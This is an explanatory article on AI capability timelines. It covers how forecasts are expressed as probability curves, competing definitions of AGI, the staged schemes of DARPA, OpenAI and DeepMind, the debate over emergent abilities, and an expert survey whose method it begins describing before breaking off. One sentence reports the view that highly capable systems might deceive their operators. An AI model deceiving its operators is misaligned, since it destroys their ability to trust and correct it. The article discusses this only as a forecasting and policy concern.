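# AI capability timelines and the staged view of narrow, generative and agentic systems

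## What a capability forecast says, and what narrow, generative and agentic mean

AI capability forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence systems will first be able to do particular things, such as write a publishable mathematics paper, replace the programmers at a software company, or do every job a person can do. Researchers call such an estimate a timeline. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around timelines, but published timelines differ by decades. This is partly because forecasters disagree about the evidence, mainly how fast the technology is improving and whether it will keep doing so, and partly because they use the same word for different events.

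Many accounts also present AI as a sequence. Narrow systems came first, generative systems such as chatbots followed, agents that carry out tasks on their own are arriving now, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, will come later. A date for any of these stages is meaningful only if the stage is defined.

### Narrow, generative and agentic systems

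A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks. A spam filter, for example, can only sort mail. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, developers using traditional machine learning need an entirely new model for a sufficiently different problem, whereas they can adapt a foundation model, trained on vast and varied data, to many problems.

A generative system produces new text, images, code or other content in response to a prompt, as when a chatbot drafts a thank-you letter.

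An agentic system, or agent, pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools with little human direction. If asked to plan a trip, a purely generative system only writes an itinerary, while an agent would also compare fares, buy the tickets, and rebook if the airline cancels a flight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, says agents differ from earlier generative models because "they can act".

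"Narrow" describes a system's breadth, "generative" its output, and "agentic" what it does in the world. The opposite of narrow is general, not generative. One system can have two of these properties or all three. A program that composes only piano music is narrow and generative. A self-driving car is narrow and agentic, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) gives autonomous driving as an example of "narrow agentic AI". A coding agent is generative and agentic because it writes new code and then runs it. If it is restricted to database queries, it is also narrow.

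Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rated four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later chatbot, with tools such as browser control; and a Waymo driverless car. They rated each system on four separate scales, all starting at zero. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the power to change the surrounding environment. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to many subgoals that need balancing, and generality is the breadth of what a system can do.

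| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The four systems in this table don't fit a single ranking. The Waymo car is the most autonomous but has less breadth than either chatbot. AlphaGo, a pure specialist, gets the same autonomy score as Claude with tools. The two researchers assigned the scores by judgement, and they acknowledge that the field still lacks agreed measures. At least one score seems too high. ChatGPT-3.5 gets level 3 on goal complexity, which requires breaking a complex goal into subgoals, yet the researchers note that it lacks the reasoning needed to split sufficiently complex requests into subtasks. Lowering that score by one would not change the pattern.

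It also matters whether a label applies to a model or to a whole system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Developers increasingly add "scaffolding", software around the model that lets it plan ahead, pursue goals and use tools. The same model can therefore be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another, and better scaffolding can make a capability forecast come true without a new model.

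The boundaries are blurry even on a single scale. AlphaFold 3 seems highly specialised, since it predicts the structures of biological molecules, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks within biology. Agents are even harder to classify. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper et al., 2025) states that no widely accepted definition exists and instead uses a loose cluster of properties, including the ability to reach a goal without precise instructions and to affect the world with little human mediation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected seven definitions from computer science. The 1995 definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. That would include a thermostat, so agents in this sense have existed for decades. A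 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that consistently serve a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a given product meets it.

### A timeline as a probability distribution

Even when the milestone (the event with a test for whether it has happened) is clear, a forecaster who is uncertain about the date needs to give the probability that it has arrived by the end of each year, rather than name a single year. If $T$ is the year in which the milestone arrives, her timeline is the curve $F(t) = P(T \le t)$, where $t$ is the year in question.

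Take an invented forecaster, Ann, who gives 10% by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2060. Her median date, the one by which she thinks the milestone as likely as not to have happened, is 2032. A newspaper might report this as "AGI by 2032". Here is what the headline loses:

- Ann sees a 10% chance of arrival by 2028. Someone responsible for safety rules may care about that number more than about the median.
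- She puts 40% on the 28 years after 2032, and another 10% on later still or never.
- Her distribution is lopsided. The 40 points between 2028 and 2032 come to ten points a year, and the 40 points between 2032 and 2060 come to fewer than one and a half.

Ben, by comparison, gives 10% by 2031, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2034. His forecast gets the same headline as Ann's, but he would be astonished to reach 2040 without the milestone. Ann gives that outcome a probability of about 39%, if her later 40 points are spread evenly over the years.

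Ann's and Ben's forecasts would also change differently if 2032 ended without the milestone and nobody had learned anything else relevant. Ann had put half of her probability on the years up to 2032. With those years ruled out, her new median would be the date by which half of the remaining probability is used up, which on the same even spread is about 2050. Her median would move back about 18 years even though she hadn't changed her mind about how AI works. Ben's new median would still fall in the early 2030s. A reader who saw only the headline dates might conclude that Ann had been badly wrong or was changing her forecast to avoid admitting a mistake, but she had given a 50% chance that the milestone would not arrive by the end of 2032.

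Sorting forecasters by their medians causes a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people with timelines of 2030 or earlier to people with later timelines. It notes that Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, at one point had a median of around 2031, which puts him in the later group even though that timeline is short by ordinary standards.

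Large surveys build these curves from a few points. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them, and averaged the curves. The averaged curve is wide partly because individuals are unsure and partly because they disagree, and it does not show how much each contributes. A gamma distribution always approaches 100% over time, so the method assigns no probability to the event never happening.

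### Conditional forecasts

Many timelines are conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when estimating the date of the survey's main milestone. Other timelines assume that no government or group of companies deliberately slows development. Such a forecast gives $P(T \le t \mid C)$, the probability of arrival by date $t$ given that condition $C$ holds, but not the probability of $C$ itself.

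Getting from there to an outright forecast takes two more numbers. Suppose someone gives 50% by 2032 if there is no deliberate slowdown and 20% if there is one, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. Then

$$P(T \le 2032) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.41.$$

Her conditional median is 2032, and her unconditional median is later. If she publishes her conditional median and a colleague with identical beliefs publishes the unconditional one, they will seem to disagree. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because if there were a slowdown in 2029, her 50% forecast could not be tested.

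Sometimes a whole analysis depends on a background condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue on their present course, if at varying rates. It lists several things that could break this assumption, including a technical plateau, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation, but does not develop that case in detail.

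A forecast can also turn out to be about something other than the event, such as how experts will later judge it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23%. According to a reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then restored the original wording after criticism. The expected share can differ from the probability, because an expert who expects the panel to split 23 to 77 might be quite sure which side will be right.

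### Capability, deployment and effect

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often treat as one. Capability comes when a system that can do a given task exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when that ability is part of widely used products or workflows. Effect, which they call "societal transformation onset", comes when its use measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

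Their example is a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045. Both can be right, because the computer scientist is forecasting capability while the economist is forecasting its effect on work. In a hypothetical case, a company has a system in its laboratory in 2029 that does most office and scientific work at human level. For security reasons, it holds the system back for two years, and the first commercial version costs more to run than the staff it would replace. Prices then fall, but banks, hospitals and ministries spend the late 2030s rewriting procedures and settling who is liable for mistakes. Employment statistics first show a clear break in 2046.

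The RAND team cite evidence both for and against expecting a gap that long. In histories of factory electrification, productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades, but ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users within two months. They add that a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own deployment.

Whether the 2030 and 2045 claims are compatible also depends on what the computer scientist means by AGI. Both can be true if AGI is defined by what a system can do, but they contradict each other if it means a system that has already transformed the economy. They are harder to reconcile if the definition includes cost, because a machine that does every task more cheaply than a person undercuts every wage. Another 15 years without major labour effects would then require a lasting obstacle, such as law, distrust, or a shortage of chips to run enough copies.

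### Definitions of AGI

The term "lacks a universal definition", as Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, though people typically use it for a possible future AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The main versions in circulation, most of them from the list that Sarma and colleagues compiled, are these:

- **Economic tasks.** The system does most economically valuable work at or above human level. The RAND team trace this to the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* uses a narrower version, limited to cognitive work.
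- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI).** In the survey by Grace and colleagues, unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- **Expert dominance.** The system matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.
- **Cognitive profile.** The system matches a well-educated adult across ten domains that psychologists use to describe human intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% on this measure, with long-term memory storage a particular weakness.
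- **Autonomy.** The system forms and pursues complex goals across many domains without people specifying the methods.
- **Automated research.** The system can do all or nearly all of AI research and development, or, in another version, the whole process of scientific discovery.
- **Transformative AI.** The system causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- **Profit.** *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits.

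These definitions differ in the tasks they cover, the human they compare against, and whether they describe an ability or a consequence. A system confined to a data centre could satisfy the "cognitive work" version but not HLMI, which also requires physical work such as wiring a new house. A company could reach the profit figure with a product well short of human ability, or lose money on one that matches any professional. "AGI by 2032" might be a cautious forecast under one of these definitions and a wild one under another, and without a definition nobody could say in 2033 whether it had come true.

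The RAND review misdescribes two milestones from the same survey. Language models wrote most of the review's prose, and the researchers then revised it and checked the citations. The review says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" for both this milestone and HLMI. In another passage, the review gives HLMI the wording of an older survey, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human. These errors do not affect the distinction between capability, deployment and effect, which does not rest on the survey. But without a deployment requirement, the definitions do not explain why the late 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, since the two milestones describe nearly the same event on paper.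 Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the 69-year gap, and one possibility they raise is that some respondents considered adoption anyway.

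## The staged pictures of AI development and whether the order holds

Anyone who forecasts that "agents" will arrive in a given year assumes that agents are a stage between earlier and later ones. Several organisations have published ordered lists of stages. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, sorts AI by where a system's knowledge comes from. OpenAI sorts mainly by the role a system could fill, and Google DeepMind by how well and how broadly it performs. The same system can therefore rank high on one list and low on another, or not fit on a list at all.

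### What each scheme sorts by

John Launchbury, then head of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described the agency's three "waves" of AI in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In the handcrafted-knowledge wave, experts write the rules of their field into a program, which then works out their consequences. His examples include scheduling software, chess programs and TurboTax, whose rules come from tax lawyers and accountants. In the statistical-learning wave, engineers show a system many examples and adjust it after each one until it mostly gives the right answers. Face and voice recognition work this way. In the contextual-adaptation wave, which was largely a research goal in 2017, systems would build models that explain what they perceive, learn from one or two examples, and give reasons for their conclusions.

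Launchbury's best evidence that the change of method mattered comes from DARPA's desert races for driverless cars. In 2004 the course was 150 miles long, and no car got further than eight miles because the vision systems could not distinguish shadows from rocks. A year later, five cars finished. Launchbury credits machine learning, though the teams had also had another year to work on their cars.

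Language models fit this scheme awkwardly. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) still placed the field in the statistical-learning wave, which is right about the method, since these models learn from enormous amounts of data. But when DARPA (2018) announced more than $2 billion for the next wave, it said statistical learning was limited partly because it could not adapt to changing conditions or explain its results. A user can now show a chatbot two examples of an unfamiliar task and have it do a third, and can ask for its reasons, though the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. DARPA had tied each set of abilities to a method, but some of the abilities it expected from a new method came at least partly from using the old one at a larger scale.

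OpenAI's scheme became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported on a staff meeting. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the five levels:

1. Chatbots, which converse.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at human level.
3. Agents, which take actions.
4. Innovators, which aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company's systems were chatbots on the verge of becoming reasoners. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, writes that a reasoner must do basic problem-solving as well as someone who has a doctorate but no tools.

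These levels describe different kinds of things rather than increasing amounts of one thing. "Chatbot" refers to an interface, "reasoner" to a comparison with people, "agent" to a way of operating, and "innovator" to a result. The definitions allow a system to meet a later level while failing an earlier one. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, can aid in invention but can't hold a conversation. The order makes more sense as a plan for one company's products, each built on the last, than as a scale for AI in general.

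Goldman objected that the list does not mention AGI. The omission also had practical consequences, because at the time OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. Axios added that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to specify as AGI.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated performance from generality in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). Above the "Emerging" level, a Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso one the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version and a general one. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The researchers rated AlphaFold as Superhuman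 Narrow AI and the September 2023 version of ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, the lowest general level.

Autonomy has its own scale, which describes how a person and a system divide the work:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example from Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts | Using a search engine |
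| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training against a chess program |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads and the person guides | Using AI to advance scientific discovery |
| 5. Agent | The AI works with full autonomy | A personal assistant, not yet possible in 2023 |

Axios overlooked this scale when it remarked that neither company's levels referred to autonomy. Morris and colleagues argue that better performance "unlocks" higher autonomy but does not require it, because a designer may prefer to keep a very capable system under close control.

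DeepMind's scheme is the most careful of the three, but it leaves a lot open. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five grades instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to judge claims about AGI, credits DeepMind's scheme with stating exactly what role autonomy plays. It also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification, and that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or their tests. DeepMind still helps choose the tests, although it also builds systems that people would rate with them. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark and did not settle which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, so two honest judges could give the same system different levels.

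### Four stages with dates

None of these three schemes gives the month when a stage began. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) needed dates to see whether employment in American occupations changed as AI advanced. They define four stages and give each of the later three a release date, when a leading company first made such a system widely available, and an "inflection date", when people started to use its capabilities widely at work. The exposure score in the last column estimates, out of 100, how far AI at that stage could do an average occupation's work.

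| Stage | Release | Wide use at work | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning before generative AI | Baseline | Baseline | 12 |
| Chatbots | November 2022 | March 2023 | 27 |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 | 36 |
| AI agents | May 2025 | January 2026 | 45 |

The release dates are those of ChatGPT, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Code. The evidence for the wide-use dates is weaker. For chatbots, it is the release of GPT-4 and ChatGPT's 100 million monthly users. For reasoning models, it is the launch of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose app became the most downloaded in the United States within a week, and OpenAI's decision to give all ChatGPT users o3-mini. For agents, it is the launch of Claude Cowork and a doubling of Claude Code's weekly users between 1 January and mid-February 2026. This evidence shows that many people took up the products but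 doesn't measure use at work, so each date could easily be off by a quarter or two.

The exposure score starts from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, which lists 19,281 tasks. A language model split each task into subtasks, about five on average, and estimated what share of the task's time each one takes. Three small language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then answered three questions about every subtask at every stage:

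- **A:** What percentage of the time now spent on it could AI save?
- **B:** Could AI complete it alone to a professional standard? (Yes or no.)
- **C:** Does a person keep an advantage on it, for instance because it needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement? (Yes or no.)

The economists average each answer over the subtasks, weighted by time, and count a yes as 100. A task's exposure score at a given stage combines the three averages with equal weight:

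$$\text{exposure} = \frac{A + B + 100 - C}{3}.$$

They reverse $C$ because a human advantage means less exposure. They then average the three models' scores and average the results across each occupation's tasks, giving more weight to tasks that more of its workers report doing.

One of their examples is preparing a tax return, which has six subtasks. These are gathering the client's documents, computing income and deductions, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising submission. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three raters, gave these answers:

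| Stage | A: time saved | B: completed alone | C: human advantage | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier machine learning | 21.1 | 0 | 80 | 13.7 |
| Chatbots | 37.8 | 0 | 80 | 19.2 |
| Reasoning models | 48.1 | 0 | 20 | 42.7 |
| AI agents | 55.1 | 80 | 20 | 71.7 |

The score rises by 29 points between reasoning models and agents. Only about two of those points come from time saved. The other 27 come from the yes-or-no question about completion, because four of the six subtasks, which take up 80% of the time, change from no to yes at once. In the previous step, to reasoning models, 20 of the 23.5 points come from the yes-or-no question about human advantage. The one rating with a continuous scale climbs steadily, and its largest gain comes with chatbots, where the total score changes least. The abrupt changes in the final column for tax preparation, with reasoning models and again with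 agents, are therefore partly a result of how the score is calculated.

Scores of this kind also can't show that the stages come in the right order. From reasoning models onward, the description of each stage includes all the capabilities of the stage before. The economists also instruct the raters that exposure may never fall from one stage to the next, and they correct any answer that breaks this rule. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the rise from 12 to 45 therefore depends on an assumed order. The stages share the sequence of chatbots, reasoning and agents with OpenAI's levels, but Dominski and colleagues cite Bloomberg's report on OpenAI's scale among their sources for that sequence, so the stages don't independently confirm the levels.

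The stages do allow comparisons of the same occupation over time. Between the first stage and the last, exposure rose by about 65 points for computer programmers and nine for dishwashers. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, occupations whose exposure rose more saw no statistically detectable change in total employment compared with occupations that had similar workforces. But the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for every 12 points of additional exposure. The same comparison for earlier years shows no such pattern. The economists don't claim that AI caused the decline, and their strictest control for remote work removes up to half of it. The decline also comes mostly from office and customer-service work, not from the technical jobs where exposure rose most.

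It is hard to attribute any of this to agents in particular. The data end two quarters after the date given for their wide use. Adding agents also raised the scores without much changing which occupations came out as most exposed, because the gain up to reasoning models and the gain up to agents have a correlation of 0.98 across occupations.

### Three systems placed in each scheme

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts based on the reward it gets. The other two systems are the 2023 version of ChatGPT and a 2026 coding agent such as Claude Code, which can write a program, run it, read the errors and try again. Some of these placements are the schemes' own examples, and the rest follow from the definitions.

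| Scheme | AlphaGo | ChatGPT, 2023 | Coding agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's waves | Statistical learning | Statistical learning | Statistical learning, with some traits of contextual adaptation |
| OpenAI's levels | No clear place | Chatbot | Agent |
| DeepMind: performance and generality | Virtuoso Narrow AI | Emerging AGI | Emerging AGI or higher, or a narrow level if judged on coding alone |
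| DeepMind: autonomy | Collaborator, as a training partner | Consultant | Consultant to Expert, depending on use |
| Dominski and colleagues | Earlier machine learning by date, but outside the description | Chatbot | AI agent |
| Narrow, generative, agentic | Narrow and agentic | Generative | Generative and agentic |

AlphaGo is the hardest system to place in these schemes. In DeepMind's scheme, it is three performance levels above the 2023 chatbot but less general. By OpenAI's wording, it takes actions, which would put it two levels above the chatbot, yet it can't do what the first level requires. The usual sequence puts it in the first stage because it is narrow and in the last because it takes actions. Dominski and colleagues describe their earliest stage with tasks such as classification, forecasting and image recognition, and leave out systems that learn to act. DARPA's scheme separates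 AlphaGo from older chess programs, even though both play board games, because they get their knowledge in different ways. *three waves of ai* (2016), a blog post from the year of AlphaGo's best-known match, already counted such systems as statistical learning.

OpenAI and DeepMind define "agent" differently. OpenAI uses the word for any system that can take actions, and places agents in the middle of its scale. DeepMind reserves "Agent" for full autonomy, its highest level of autonomy, which its researchers thought would probably require Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. A programmer who gives Claude Code a bug to fix and checks the result is using an agent in OpenAI's sense, but at most an Expert in DeepMind's. If she only asks the same model to suggest the next few lines, DeepMind would class it as a Consultant. A 2023 prediction that "agents" would be common by 2026 would therefore have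 been right by OpenAI's definition and wrong by DeepMind's.

### Whether the order holds

The sequence from narrow to generative to agentic is wrong as a history of AI as a whole. AlphaGo was playing professional-level Go more than six years before ChatGPT came out. The cars that finished DARPA's desert course in 2005 pursued a goal over many steps and chose their own actions without a driver, which makes them agents by any of the usual definitions. In 2017 Launchbury described a DARPA ship that could spend a couple of months at sea without human direction. These narrow machines were agents before generative systems were in wide use. There are therefore at least three defensible dates for the arrival of agents: 2005 or earlier, May 2025 and January 2026.

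Later stages don't replace earlier ones. Prabhakar states in *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as DARPA's director, that the first wave "is still advancing and solving hard problems". Launchbury's example was a DARPA contest in which programs built on handcrafted knowledge searched computer code for weaknesses. Spam filters also remain useful even though chatbots can recognise spam, because a filter is far cheaper to run on a billion messages. A staged picture with one box per period hides this overlap and can lead readers to think that narrow AI is obsolete.

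The order better describes products built on large language models, where chatbots came first, reasoning models second and general-purpose agents third. Dominski and colleagues gave their raters stage descriptions in which a chatbot's reasoning gets worse on chains longer than three or four steps, while a reasoning model can handle ten or more. A system that has to find a file, change it, run a test and interpret the failure needs the longer chains. Better reasoning therefore probably helped make agents practical, which would explain why they came after reasoning models.

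Even here the last step can come from scaffolding, without a new model. Dominski and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking as an example of a reasoning model and "Claude with computer use" as an example of an agent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing AI against human abilities, recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because the parts are increasingly hard to separate. It acknowledges the odd consequence that the same model counts as more intelligent with better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

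### Uneven ability

AI systems rarely reach roughly the same standard in everything, although a stage label suggests that they do. Morris and colleagues rated chatbots in September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and at tasks that depend on getting facts right. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, although it often gave hands the wrong number of fingers. Launchbury had described a similar problem with image recognition. After an engineer changed a photograph of a panda in a way that people couldn't see, the system identified it as a gibbon with 99% certainty. Researchers now often call this unevenness "jagged" capability.

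Burnell and colleagues respond by replacing the single level with a profile. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving AI systems and a sample of people the same tasks and recording the percentage of people each system outperforms on each faculty. A system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle with some real work.

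How a system's scores are summarized can change its classification. Suppose a system outperforms 95% of people on eight of the ten faculties, but only 30% on learning and on memory. Its average is the 82nd percentile. On Burnell's reading, it has two serious weaknesses. On DeepMind's earlier scale, it could be an Expert AGI if eight faculties out of ten count as "most" cognitive tasks and the comparison group is the same. But Morris and colleagues also hold that finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to deny it a level, and they expect the required share of tasks to be very high. So the system could also stay at Emerging, as the scale has no fixed rule for reaching a higher level.

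The comparison groups also differ. The 2023 levels use skilled adults, whereas the 2026 profile uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It is easy to beat half of that sample at writing computer code, because most of them can't program at all, but much harder to beat half of professional programmers. A system's "50th percentile" rating could therefore mean very different abilities in the two DeepMind publications.

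Profiles are more informative than levels, but nobody could draw a complete one from the tests that existed in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests were public, so models might have been trained on the answers. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers still need to show how a weakness in a given faculty affects real work.

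Uneven ability matters for safety because a system can acquire skills in a dangerous order. In Morris and colleagues' example, a system might master chemical engineering before it acquires sound ethical judgement, and a general level that averaged the two would hide the problem. Uneven ability also helps explain why coding agents became common while the same models were still unreliable at other tasks. Morris and colleagues expected that it might allow systems more autonomy on tasks that suited their strengths.

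### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Stages are easier to justify if abilities arrive in jumps, which seemed to be the case in 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. If abilities arrive this way, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from smaller models' scores, and a forecast of the next stage is little better than a guess.

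Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the choice of metric, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If researchers instead measure the probability the model assigns to each piece of the answer, the same models improve smoothly with size.

Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is then $p^{10}$.

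| Accuracy per symbol | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When a model's accuracy on each symbol rises from 50% to 70%, its exact-match score barely moves off zero. The smaller rise from 90% to 99% adds 55 percentage points to that score. Plotted on its own, the exact-match score in the right-hand column looks like an ability that appears suddenly. Anyone who had also tracked the per-symbol accuracy in the left-hand column could have anticipated the rise.

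*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes two further ways Schaeffer and colleagues supported this. They found that most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, showed no emergence, and they produced jumps in image-processing networks through their choice of experimental design. But the survey calls the criterion for emergence in the BIG-Bench count debatable, because a task qualified only if the range of scores across model sizes was 100 times the median difference. It also points to tasks where scores still jump after the metric is changed, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

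In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a smooth metric can improve while a model learns nothing about the task. Their example is a multiple-choice test scored with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer, so lower is better. If there are four options and each is correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. A model that puts 25% on every option always scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$, which is half as much, although neither model uses the question to choose its probabilities. A smooth curve may therefore show a long period of this kind of improvement before the ability itself begins to develop.

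The same researchers propose tracking a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, instead of its size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports their conclusion that abilities appear once the loss falls to a tipping point, which remains even when abilities are measured with continuous metrics. If that holds up, emergence becomes more predictable in one respect, because loss falls smoothly, but researchers still have to find the tipping point for each ability. The same overview reports a different explanation from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the apparent new abilities to a combination of in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), memory and knowledge of language.

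The metric argument seems to refute the general claim that abilities jump unpredictably, but it doesn't seem to show that no ability ever does. It also matters less to users than to forecasters, because users want the whole program to work, and the all-or-nothing score measures that. An agent that must get 50 steps right in a row and can't repair its mistakes succeeds about 8% of the time at 95% accuracy per step, and about 61% of the time at 99%. A small gain in per-step accuracy therefore makes the agent much more useful, and a company could honestly announce a new stage. Forecasters who want to predict when that will happen should still measure per-step accuracy, because it gives earlier warning.

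### The case for stages

The best defence of stages is that their boundaries often coincide with real changes in how people build and use AI. Driverless cars before and after machine learning are one example. Another comes from Dominski and colleagues, who compared their scores for occupations' exposure to different kinds of AI with a survey that asked American workers whether they used generative AI. Use had almost no correlation with exposure to earlier machine learning (−0.01), but a correlation of 0.40 with exposure to chatbots and 0.57 with exposure to reasoning models. So generative AI reached a different set of jobs from earlier machine learning, and a forecaster who had extended the old pattern would have looked for its effects in the wrong places. The figures don't support the boundary between reasoning models and agents, since exposure to agents also has a correlation of 0.57 with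 use, but the survey ended in May 2026, which may have been too early.

Stages can help officials see which problems to prepare for, while a government that thinks only about a single arrival date for AGI could miss problems that arise earlier. Morris and colleagues expect most harm below the Expert AGI level to come from people who misuse systems or make mistakes with them. They associate Expert AGI with large-scale displacement of workers, and Virtuoso AGI with systems that might deceive their operators. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published the same year, made its levels more binding by linking the dangerous capabilities at each one to required safeguards.

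This purpose requires a shared vocabulary, but there is no agreed definition of the most important word, "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compiles many competing criteria. A law that used OpenAI's definition would cover a coding assistant that a programmer checks line by line, while one that used DeepMind's might cover nothing on the market. Legislators could avoid the problem by stating the conditions a system must meet, such as being able to spend money or change files for an hour without a person approving each action. Forecasters can do the same, so that their forecasts can be checked without deciding whether a system belongs to a third wave or a fourth stage.

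## Surveys and forecasting panels

The simplest way to estimate when AI will reach a milestone is to ask people who know the field. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and its 2023 survey was probably the largest of its kind at the time. But the estimate depends on whom the surveyors ask, how they word the question and how they combine thousands of conflicting answers, and some of these choices move the date by decades.

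### From answers to a date

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues listed everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of these people and offered each $50 to complete a survey that took about 16 minutes. Of those, 2,778 (15%) replied. To keep the survey short, they gave each respondent only some of the questions.

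They also asked about dates in two different forms, and assigned each respondent to one of them at random:

- **Year form.** In how many years will the milestone have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened?
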